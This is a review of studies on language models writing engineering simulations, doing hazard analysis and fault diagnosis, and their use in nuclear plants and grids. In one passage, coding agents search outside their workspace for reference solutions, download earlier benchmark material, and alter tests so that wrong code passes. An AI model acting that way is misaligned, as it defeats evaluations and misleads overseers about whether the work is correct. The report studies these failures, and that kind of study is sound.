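The methods are all known, so the tasks test whether a model can implement textbook mechanics correctly, not whether it can understand a new system. Three versions of a plate-bending task use the Specht triangle, a specialised element with long formulas. The 15 models succeeded in 53 of 75 attempts when the prompt supplied code for just those formulas, but in only 6 when it supplied no code. They could carry out the rest of the analysis but mostly could not produce the formulas, which are hard to recall or derive.

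Hamdi and colleagues also asked each model to write tests for such programs. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the correct program and rejected faulty ones that the researchers had prepared. Astra had the highest success rate, at 82.6%. A model's skill at writing simulations is a poor guide to its skill at testing them. Fable 5.1 was the best at writing the programs, but only 49.9% of its tests were successful, while GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time and successful tests 74.3% of the time.

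### How far running the code helps

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run, test and correct their programs. They used two harnesses: SimpleAgent, which the researchers wrote for the study, and OpenHands, a general framework for coding agents. The table shows the average share of correct programs.

| Model | One answer, nothing run | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
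| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

Running the code usually helped, but less than it did in the rare programming languages or with Specula. One reason is that an agent in these tasks has no recorded behaviour to compare its results with. It can see when a program crashes, but it has to work out the right numbers itself. Some losses had a simpler cause. Kimi K3, for example, used up its budget in OpenHands without submitting anything.

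Results also varied between attempts. With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 96.5% chance of producing at least one correct program in three attempts, which is useful only if the user can tell which program is correct. The estimated chance that all three would be correct was 77.1%.

In early trials with OpenHands, some agents searched for the reference solutions outside their workspace, so the researchers had to isolate the agents. The agents still had internet access, and some downloaded material from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark.

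### Why the agents' own tests missed errors

In 249 cases, an agent finished its work and submitted a wrong program. Every one of these agents had carried out some checks. Hamdi and colleagues had other language models classify what went wrong with the checks, and a case could fall into several categories:

- In 73.1% of cases, the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh.
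- In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have, such as a symmetric stiffness matrix.
- In 28.5%, the program and the test shared an error. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results.
- In 12.0%, the agent changed the test or explained away the discrepancy. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output.

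In a smaller number of cases, the agent changed the program after testing it, or set a tolerance so loose that the test was useless. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was checking, so a structure that did not move would have passed. The percentages are approximate because the three models that first judged the cases agreed completely on only 104 of the 249.

These findings led the researchers to split programming and testing between two agents. One writes the program, and the other writes tests from the task description without seeing the code. The tester keeps its tests from one version to the next and decides when to submit. In one run, the first program by Fable 5.1 matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes and found failures. It also shifted the edges of the body sideways by the same amount. Every point should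 have moved by that amount, but one interior point moved by the wrong distance. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

With Astra writing and Fable testing, 92.9% of the programs were correct, and the chance of three correct attempts in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone. Neither model could run code when it worked alone, so part of the gain may come from running code and using more computation rather than from the second agent. Astra was the better tester on paper, but with Astra testing and Fable writing, 88.2% of the programs were correct, though the difference is only four programs out of 85.

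Both agents work from the same task description, so if it specifies the wrong support or omits a crack, the error would end up in both the program and its tests.

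## Hazard analysis and fault diagnosis

In hazard analysis, engineers look for what a description of a system leaves out, such as a crack or an unintended interaction. In fault diagnosis, they start with a system that is already malfunctioning and work back to the cause. Both rely partly on textbook knowledge and partly on facts about the particular plant.

### Four methods

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a system or the steps of a procedure, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects of each failure. Teams often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

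In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant's drawings section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling line, the team asks what could stop the flow, what would follow and what would protect the plant. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the chemical industry widely adopted the method after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people. In its guidance, the ministry calls for a team from several disciplines with substantial experience of the system.

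A *fault tree* starts from one unwanted event, such as loss of cooling, and works backwards through its possible causes. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur to produce the event above them, while any one of those joined by an OR gate is enough. An engineer who has a probability for each basic cause can calculate the probability of the unwanted event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces the systematic use of fault trees in nuclear power to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which combined them with *event trees*, diagrams that run forwards from an initial failure to its possible outcomes.

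*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) addresses accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes it, analysts name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, draw the control structure, look for *unsafe control actions*, and write constraints to prevent them. An action such as opening a valve can be unsafe if it is missing, is wrong in the circumstances, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough.

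| Method | What general knowledge supplies | What only the particular system can supply |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The ways in which pumps, valves and sensors fail | The effect of each failure in this plant, and whether anyone would notice it |
| HAZOP | Guide words and the common causes of each deviation | Where this pipe leads and which safeguards protect it |
| Fault tree | The logic of the gates and typical failure rates | Which parts share a supply, a room or a maintenance crew |
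| STPA | The four ways in which a control action can be unsafe | Who controls what, with which feedback, and when an action becomes dangerous |

### Two pumps and one power supply

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails on demand with probability 0.01. A standard fault tree joins the two failures with an AND gate and multiplies them:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

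Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that both motors draw on one power supply, which fails with probability 0.001. The plant then loses cooling if the supply fails, or if the supply works and both pumps fail:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

The true figure is eleven times the first one. This calculation assumes that 0.01 covers only faults in the pump itself. If the 0.01 already includes power failures, the result is 0.00108, and the conclusion is the same.

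The whole difference arises because the two pumps share a supply, which also determines the remedy. Adding a third pump on the same supply would lower the probability only from about 0.0011 to 0.0010, whereas the standard multiplication would give a hundredfold reduction. Giving each of the two pumps an independent supply would lower the probability to about 0.00012.

A language model can suggest that any two pumps might fail together because they share a power supply, since textbooks cover such *common-cause failures*. To find out whether a particular pair shares one, it would have to trace each motor's cable back through the switchboards on the electrical drawings and see whether the two paths meet. The piping and instrumentation diagrams that teams use in a HAZOP do not normally show how the motors get their power, so a model given only those would also need the electrical drawings.

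### Reading connections from drawings

Recent models identify the components on a drawing much more reliably than the connections between them. In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the piping and instrumentation diagrams of a nitrogen plant and a flue gas cleaning plant. They ran each method ten times and measured the share of connections the model got right.

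| What the model used to work out the connections | Nitrogen plant | Flue gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| The drawing | 56% | 59% |
| The drawing and a short description of the process | 60% | 67% |
| A list of component tags, without design rules | 50% | 38% |
| The tags, the description and a document of design rules | 81% | 74% |

The model worked out the connections best without the drawing. It had extracted the tags from the drawing in an earlier step, and it inferred the connections from the components' names and the usual layout of such plants. This works well for a plant that follows convention. But a bypass added during a repair may not show up in the names or the usual layout, and this method would then miss it.

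Zhu and colleagues never gave the model the drawing and the design rules together, so the comparison does not show that the drawing is useless. Even the best reconstruction of the nitrogen plant, which has 38 components and 53 connections, needed 24 corrections on average.

Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on computer-generated diagrams, using a score that penalises both missed and invented items. Both models scored about 97% on components. On the connections in circuit diagrams, GPT-5.6 scored 77.0% and Opus 5 scored 56.9%. Across all kinds of diagram, GPT-5.6's score for connections fell from 94.4% on simple diagrams to 76.8% on difficult ones. To find a shared supply, a model has to trace both pumps to it. If each pump had one direct connection to the supply, and the model got each connection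 right 77% of the time, independently, it would find the shared supply about 59% of the time. Real paths run through several connections, which would lower that figure further.

Guo and colleagues also trained a small open model for the task. It scored 86.4% on the circuits but 53.2% on network-style diagrams from an outside collection, where GPT-5.6 scored 68.7%, so the training did not carry over well to unfamiliar drawings.

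A plant with machine-readable drawings can avoid the problem. *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to store such drawings as a network of components and connections that a language model can query. If the electrical drawings existed in this form, an ordinary program could list everything upstream of both pumps, and the model would only have to write the right query. The answer would still be wrong if someone had rewired a pump without updating the drawing.

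### Comparisons with expert analyses

Researchers need a reference list to count the hazards that a model misses or invents, but nobody can show that such a list is complete. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. So if a model reports a hazard that is not on the experts' list, the model may have invented it or the experts may have missed it.

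Some reference lists also come largely from language models. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) is a test that uses fault trees for 126 failure scenarios. Experts wrote three of the trees and reviewed the other 123, which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted. If both the models and the reviewers omitted a cause, it is missing from the reference, so the test cannot show that another model misses it too.

The best evidence that models can add to an expert analysis comes from radiotherapy. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied a web-based system that plans radiation treatment automatically. Two earlier expert FMEAs of the system had listed 68 and 290 possible failures. The new team included three medical physicists, three software developers and some quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience of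 the system. Each member questioned one of four language models in their own way, and some gave the model the user manual.

The models produced 190 candidates. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that were absent from the earlier analyses. Three of the 79 exceeded the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned responsibility among staff. In the worst of these, users skip their own quality checks because they assume the software has already done them. Two groups of clinical users in South Africa considered several of the highest-ranked risks plausible but said their own procedures made some unlikely.

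Most of the new failures were minor, with an average risk priority number of 36 in the experts' scoring. Whether a failure counted as new was partly a matter of judgement, since an earlier FMEA had already listed omitted quality checks, though with a different cause. Nair and colleagues do not report how many of the previously known failures the models found, so the study does not show what the models would miss. It also had no control group, and the same team might have found some of the 79 in the same time without a model.

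The models ranked the risks little better than chance, so their ranking would have been of little use to a team deciding which risks to deal with first. It agreed with the experts' ranking for only 53% of pairs of failures, where chance would give 50%. The models' average risk priority number was 110, three times the experts' figure.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, set GPT-4o and three other models a harder test. Each had to produce a complete HAZOP worksheet from one plant drawing, and the researchers compared the results with a worksheet prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid for the plant. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. These models are now old, so the percentages are out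 of date, but similarity of wording remains a poor measure of a hazard analysis because a worksheet can use an expert's vocabulary and still consist mostly of invalid scenarios.

### Risk classes for cars

Newer models also struggle to judge how serious a hazard is. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial car projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. Certified safety engineers had analysed the cases in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case independently, agreeing about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the disagreements.

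Nine models had to describe the hazard in each case and rate three things: how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be, and how easily people could avoid it. A fixed table in the car safety standard ISO 26262 converts these ratings into a risk class. The best model, GPT-5.5, assigned the correct class in 41.5% of cases and scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A program that used a few fixed rules scored 0.171 on the same measure, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

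When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly put 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety measures in the lowest category, which requires none, up from 14.9% without written reasoning. Because the lowest category is the most common, a model can gain accuracy by choosing it more often. The accuracy of one Qwen model rose from 23.7% to 53.3% with written reasoning, so a buyer who compared models on accuracy alone could choose one that overlooks serious risks.

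Wu and colleagues conclude that the models describe hazards well but rate them badly. The scores they report only partly support the first claim. The models nearly always named the right people at risk, but none scored above 0.200 out of 1 for the chain of events in the particular scenario.

One published example suggests that the models may have been given less information than the experts. The experts' description has the car going downhill, and the researchers criticize the model for writing "straight urban road". But the scenario printed with the example does not mention a slope, and the model's input may not have mentioned one either.

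### Completing the STPA checklist

STPA's checklist suits a language model, but drawing the control structure is harder to automate. Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, used without human help, failed to apply systems thinking and did not build on their own earlier answers. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* applied ChatGPT to emergency braking in cars and to managing electricity demand. It also found ChatGPT inadequate without human help, but concluded that a carefully designed collaboration between ChatGPT and people could outperform human experts.

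Tetteh and colleagues enforce the checklist with software. For every controller and control action, their tool creates four slots, one for each way the action can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

This guarantees a complete checklist only for the control actions the model has already listed. The model writes the control structure freely, and a controller it leaves out gets no slots. If it omitted the operator who can switch both pumps to the same supply, for example, the finished table would have no empty cell to show the omission.

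### Whether a model's list widens or narrows the search

The case for using models is that they are cheap and can work through long checklists without fatigue. In Lee's study, the cheapest model produced a HAZOP worksheet for about one cent. An expert can quickly delete an irrelevant suggestion, while one real hazard that the team had missed may justify the whole exercise, as with Nair's three high-risk findings.

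Siddique, by contrast, argues that starting from a model's list can make a team worse at finding hazards. The team may adopt the list's categories and find it harder to think of hazards outside them. It may spend 60% to 70% of its time, by Siddique's estimate, checking the list instead of exploring. Engineers may doubt a hazard that the model did not mention, and managers may shorten the schedule because the first draft took minutes. Siddique argues that these effects multiply. For instance, if each of the four left a team with 80% of its previous ability to find hazards, together they would leave it with 41%.

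Both effects can occur at once, so their relative size matters. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, of which a team alone would find 70 and a model 50, and each finds hazards independently of the other. If they work separately, their merged list will contain 85 hazards. If the team reads the model's list first and becomes less thorough, the merged list will still contain more than 70 as long as the team's own search would find more than 40 of the 100.

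That calculation favours the model, because the two lists are unlikely to be independent. Both will include a seized pump, and the hazards specific to the plant may appear only on the team's list. In the extreme case, all 50 of the model's hazards are among the team's 70. The model's list then adds nothing, and any hazard the team overlooks because of it is a loss.

The order of work may therefore matter more than the choice of model. Siddique recommends that people and the model work separately and then merge their results, or that people finish their own analysis before using the model to look for gaps. In a third arrangement, the model only formats and cross-references. Nair's study resembles the second arrangement, since experts had completed two analyses before anyone consulted a model. Its good result is compatible with Siddique's warning about teams that start from the model's list.

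Neither work measures how a model's list changes what a team finds. Siddique's paper presents a theory with estimated values. The closest experiment it cites involved 758 consultants, not safety engineers, and found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. A direct test would randomly assign teams to work without a model, or to see its list before or after doing their own analysis, and then count the hazards each team found.

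### Diagnosing faults in cloud services

Fault diagnosis uses the same facts about a system to reason from a failure back to its cause. If both cooling pumps fail when the plant needs them, the probability that the shared supply has failed is 0.001 divided by 0.0011, or about 91%. An engineer who does not know that the pumps share a supply will start by inspecting the pumps.

The largest tests of diagnosis use cloud services, where researchers can cause faults deliberately and record everything. Such a service consists of many small programs that call one another, so a fault in one can produce errors in others. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 90 cases from eight public datasets. The table shows how often each kind of method named the faulty component first. The figures for language models are averages over three mid-tier models.

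| Method | First answer right |
|---|---|
| Language model in a simple harness | 65–77% |
| Published diagnostic agents with partly fixed procedures | 16–53% |
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% |
| Random ranking | 5.5% |

In the simple harnesses, the model either received all the evidence at once or chose what to look up. Stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra reached 74% to 87%. In one case, the log of a shopping-cart program showed refused connections to an inventory program rising from 43 before the fault to 609 during it, while successful stock checks fell from 3,205 to none. A model that had this log correctly named the inventory program. One of the published agents can take only the steps in its built-in procedures, so it does not obtain such evidence if the chosen procedure does not include reading logs.

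These results are good, but the test cases were cleaner than many real incidents. The researchers excluded cases with several faults, no visible evidence of the fault, or a disturbance already present before the fault. Every method also received the time of the incident and a list of candidate components. Bi and colleagues cite audits in which simple rules, or guesses that used no data from the system, scored well on some public datasets. A high score on those datasets may reflect knowledge of which faults the test designers tend to choose.

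### Known faults and faults absent from the records

A model can recognise a fault that its training data describe. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests this ability. Its 754 cases, created in two working systems, cover 57 types of fault taken from official documentation, developer forums and academic papers. The agent receives a list of the permitted components and fault types and can query the recorded state of the system. The best of eleven models named both the component and the fault type correctly in 78% of cases on one system and 68% on the other.

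Wang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had gathered the evidence needed to justify their answers. GPT-5 gave the right answer without that evidence in 33.1% of all cases on one system and 29.4% on the other. Some agents never traced the failure to the component they blamed. An agent can reach an unsupported right answer by matching the symptoms to a common cause, but this method fails when an uncommon fault produces the same symptoms.

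A fault absent from the records would test whether a model can work from the system's structure rather than from past cases. Cloud-OpsBench cannot include such a fault, because it gives the agent a list that contains every correct answer. Bi's cases come closer, since the model has to name only the faulty component and could locate an unfamiliar kind of fault from the pattern of errors. However, the score does not measure whether the model understood what had gone wrong. The closest evidence on unfamiliar mechanisms is still the experiments in invented worlds, where even GPT-6 Astra seldom worked out an unannounced change in full.

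There is much less evidence from industrial plant. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a tool that automatically generates a model of how faults spread through equipment and lets engineers query that model in ordinary language. The researchers tested it on a moderately sized system with a selected set of typical questions. They report that experts must still review and correct the generated models, and warn that gates and success conditions are often essential to the path a fault takes. If the generated model of the two pumps left out the gate for the shared supply, every answer about a loss of cooling would point to the pumps.

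## Current use in nuclear plants and power grids, and the rules that apply

There is little evidence on how well language models diagnose industrial faults, but many plants already use them for other work. The US nuclear industry has adopted them especially quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October report by the magazine IEEE Spectrum that AI tools were offered to nearly all 94 US reactors during the year and accepted at most of them. The figure covers AI tools in general. So far the plants use AI mostly for paperwork and searching records, although the report describes it as being integrated into their "operations". The language models' output goes to people, and the models have no part in running the reactors.

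Nuclear plants also use two older kinds of automation. Conventional automatic control follows fixed logic written by engineers. A reactor protection system, for example, shuts down the reactor when enough of its independent sensor channels read outside the limits. Other machine-learning tools do one narrow job with one kind of data. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026) describes two from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. One finds concrete defects in drone photographs, and the other marks the parts of an ultrasonic inspection that an examiner should study closely.

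The uses of language models fall into four roles, which depend to very different degrees on modelling a system the model has not seen.

| Role | Typical use | Status in late 2026 | Need to model an unfamiliar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Searching regulations, reports and plant records | Everyday use | Low, until someone applies an old record to a different plant |
| Drafting analysis | Writing chapters of a safety analysis | Trials | Moderate for describing a plant, high for analysing accidents |
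| Advising operators | Suggesting causes of a fault | Test versions and plans | High, because the fault may be new |
| Acting on equipment | Supervising or running a reactor | Research | High, and an error can take effect before anyone checks it |

### NIVA

The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon developed with EPRI, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). Plants that belong to these bodies can use it. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported NIVA's launch in August.

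NIVA had two modules at launch, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions from regulatory guides, INPO standards, NEI guidance and EPRI technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of past plant events and lets users ask follow-up questions about the results. A third module, for troubleshooting, was still in development.

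The search uses FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained on 53 million pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These models turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*, the software finds the passages closest to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them with citations. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers new era nuclear AI* reports that Atomic Canyon built its own search models because commercial ones handled nuclear jargon poorly.

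An engineer can use citations to check whether a record supports the answer, but not to find relevant records that the search missed. Such misses are hardest to avoid when the fault is unusual, because the most useful report may describe different symptoms in different words.

NIVA also searches the industry's shared knowledge, not the details of one plant. It could find reports of pumps that failed together because they shared a power supply, but it could not determine whether two pumps at a particular plant share one. Atomic Canyon sells a separate product, Neutron, that searches a plant's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

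### What the pilots measured

Plants tried NIVA's assistants for six months before the launch. Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants. In slides from March, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, Austin (2026) lists four more operators on the oversight committee: PG&E, Southern, OPG and NextEra. He states that the pilot would determine the cost of a full version, and he labels every screenshot as unverified output.

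The launch reports in Axios, World Nuclear News and Nuclear Engineering International include no accuracy figures from the pilot and no count of relevant records that the search missed. Nuclear Engineering International states that field-testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved that the AI could handle nuclear terms without dangerous errors, but gives no supporting data.

Diablo Canyon began using Atomic Canyon's software in 2024. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025) quotes a plant official who estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, roughly the working time of seven or eight full-time employees. The official called the software a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". In October 2026, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, still expected people to keep making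 operating decisions for a very long time because of the risks and the regulations, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

Other companies' tools do similar work. Southern Nuclear uses agents built with Microsoft Copilot to gather information for maintenance staff, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*. The start-up Nuclearn reports more than 65 US partners. One of them, the reactor designer NuScale, expects Nuclearn's tools to cut search times by up to 80%, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). The 80% figure comes from the companies themselves, and faster searches are not necessarily more complete.

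EPRI has released one accuracy figure, for an assistant that answers questions about dismantling old plants. In initial tests, the assistant answered 80% of questions prepared by experts correctly or partly correctly. The figure does not separate correct answers from partly correct ones, which matters because a partly correct answer can be useful in a literature search but dangerous in a work instruction.

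### Drafting a safety analysis

Material recalled from training data can do more harm when a tool drafts a safety analysis, because the analysis has to describe a particular plant. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Idaho National Laboratory by having a Microsoft tool write the first chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The reactor would be housed in an existing test building that can host reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. The tool used GPT-4o, an old model, because the laboratory's government cloud did not yet offer newer ones.

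Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the chapter and found features of other reactor types, such as control by boric acid and emergency core cooling systems. The chapter also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, 30 times the building's limit. One reviewer suspected that the model had generalised from larger gas-cooled reactors. These are errors of recall, similar to those in Claude's specification of the etcd database, which mostly reproduced the published Raft protocol.

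The researchers could reduce or worsen this problem by changing the tool's settings. The tool splits the source documents into passages and uses only those whose relevance score passes a threshold. With the threshold at 20%, the draft included plausible features, such as decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, that had no clear basis in the documents. The draft stayed closer to the documents when the threshold was 100%, but it lost real details, including the wind and snow loads. These observations come from only a few drafts, so they are a rough guide.

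Newer models did better on one section of the chapter, which describes the main structures. The researchers scored each draft from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 5, GPT-5.2 3.3 and the Microsoft tool 2.5. Both newer models correctly reported the limit in the design documents on leakage from the building, 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, while the Microsoft tool gave 10,500.

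Even Claude's draft needed careful review. One passage, which the researchers quote as an example of good technical content, describes a protection system with "2-out-of-4" voting, in which any two of four channels can shut the reactor down. But it lists only three channels, A, B and C. The draft may have left out a fourth channel, or the design documents may be inconsistent. A reviewer would have to find out which, because the number of channels affects how many failures the system can tolerate.

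The analysts estimated that the GPT-4o draft would save about half the time of writing the document by hand. This is an expert judgement, as nobody timed a team with the tool against a team without it. The test covered a general description of the plant. A chapter on accidents would depend much more on how the parts interact, and an error there would be harder to spot than one that makes a reactor 30 times too large. Sinha Roy and colleagues note that no objective standard exists for judging AI-written nuclear documents. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory had announced plans for a set of tests in September 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*.

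Other trials are moving closer to licensing. In April 2026 the American Nuclear Society reported that the US Department of Energy had completed a demonstration in which a tool from Everstar wrote chapter 5 of a licence application. *Nuclear Industry Use of AI* (Slider and Voelsing, 2025) describes a six-month pilot, planned by NEI, of a tool that lists the regulatory requirements for a document and assesses how well the document meets each one. Such a tool could find a missing topic, but it would be less useful for detecting a fluent description of the wrong plant, because the document could cover every requirement and still be false.

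### Advice during faults

NIVA would have to go beyond search to advise operators. In March, Austin scheduled the troubleshooting module for the second quarter of 2026, but in August Atomic Canyon was still developing it and planned a pilot for later in the year. Nuclear Engineering International expects the module to take plant staff through a problem step by step and suggest possible points of failure, with a citation for each suggestion. A citation showing how a valve failed at another plant would not establish that the same thing is happening at this one.

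EPRI already offers its members a test version of a similar chatbot, TroubleBot. The user describes a problem and can upload drawings, manuals and design documents. TroubleBot returns a table of supporting and refuting evidence, with the document and page for each item. This format is sensible because keeping track of rival explanations helped GPT-5.5 in the simulated physics worlds. But TroubleBot's advice will depend on how well it reads the connections in the uploaded drawings, which is still difficult for recent models. Czeszumska gives no accuracy figures for TroubleBot.

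Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID monitors nuclear plants and diagnoses faults. According to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *Nuclear power is back and now AI can help manage the reactors*, it combines automated reasoning with language models that notify staff of a problem and explain it. If the reasoning program identifies the fault and the language model only explains it, the diagnosis does not depend on the language model's recall. Staff could still act on a poor explanation of a correct diagnosis.

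### Training simulators

Operators practise rare faults on simulators, which compute how a plant would respond. In October 2026, Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions announced that they would connect their products. According to Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, the companies plan to let instructors using GSE's simulators write scenarios in ordinary language, get automatic summaries of a trainee's performance and generate explanations of the plant's physics. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data in its own products to support operators' decisions, explore large numbers of scenarios and test proposed plant modifications.

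These uses carry different risks. If a language model writes a scenario, the simulator still computes what happens, and an instructor can reject a scenario that makes no sense. A generated explanation has no such safeguard. The simulator might correctly show the pressure falling while the language model gives the wrong reason, and a trainee could rely on that reason in a real event.

Testing plant modifications is the most demanding use, because a modification may introduce an effect that the simulator omits. The companies have announced a collaboration but have not reported any results.

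### Tools for the power grid

Much of the new work on power grids in the United States comes from the Genesis Mission, a government programme for AI in science and energy. The U.S. Department of Energy announced 278 awards, of which universities lead 168 and companies 19, so most are research projects rather than tools in use. The department says one of the programme's aims is to make decisions about planning and operating the grid 20 to 100 times faster.

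Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes the most ambitious speed target. Over three years, the laboratory and its partners will develop a "grid foundation model" to simulate what happens when new loads, such as data centres, join the grid. The goal is to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. The model is meant to simulate a grid, not to write text as a language model does, so evidence of its performance should come from comparisons with conventional grid calculations.

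A model this fast could find dangerous combinations planners would never have time to examine. But if it were right in 99.9% of a billion scenarios, it would still be wrong about a million, and those errors might be concentrated among the unusual conditions that planners most want to study. A conventional solver could recheck the scenarios the model labels dangerous, but not all those it wrongly labels safe.

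Other awards are closer to daily operations. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, mentions tools to support grid operators in real time. Arizona State University's *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) describes a planning tool to keep the grid reliable through unprecedented challenges, which by definition have little or no precedent in the records. These awards were made in July 2026, too recently for performance results, and the announcements contain none.

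### AI that acts on equipment

Using AI to control a reactor directly is still at the research stage. Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia are working on PROMETHEUS, which POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) describes as the first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The project is not necessarily based on language models, since an autonomous reactor could use conventional control and specialised machine learning for most of its work.

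Texas A&M University's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes AROMA-GPT, a language-model agent intended to supervise and control advanced reactors. This is the most demanding of the four roles. An advanced reactor has little or no operating history, so the agent cannot rely on records of how that design behaves during faults. It would also have to notice when the plant no longer matched its system model, which agents often failed to do in the simulated worlds with hidden causes.

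### Nuclear regulation

Most current uses of language models at US reactors do not need approval from the NRC, which licenses the reactors. Slider and Voelsing, who represent the industry through NEI, told an NRC workshop in September 2025 that many uses fall outside its requirements because they only retrieve information or automate administrative tasks. They expected the first formal submissions to involve image and pattern recognition, with generative AI coming later. They also called for flexible rules whose strictness depends on how a plant uses the AI, which implies that the NRC had not yet settled on such rules.

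General US regulations still apply when a language model contributes to a safety analysis. They have long required quality assurance for safety-related design work, and a documented evaluation before a plant makes certain changes to the equipment or procedures described in its safety analysis. The plant's owner must meet these requirements even if a language model wrote the first draft. The regulations require the analysis to fit the plant's design conditions, but they were not written with a model's training distribution in mind.

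In 2024, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts also published non-binding joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. Under them, an AI system is considered more significant when it has more autonomy or its failure would have worse consequences, which broadly matches the order of the four roles in the table.

### Aviation and industrial control systems

European aviation guidance deals most directly with the conditions an AI system was designed for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system should work as intended. For a tool that predicts the strength of columns, the domain would include the range of slenderness and the grades of steel. If the developer had trained and tested the tool only on columns with a slenderness above 140, a column at 40 would be outside its domain,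 and any answer the tool gives should include a warning.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning for defined tasks, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications. A general-purpose language model fits this guidance poorly because its developer does not build it for one task and an aircraft manufacturer cannot list what its training data contain. A manufacturer could define a narrow domain for one use of the model, but would still have to demonstrate that the model performs well throughout that domain.

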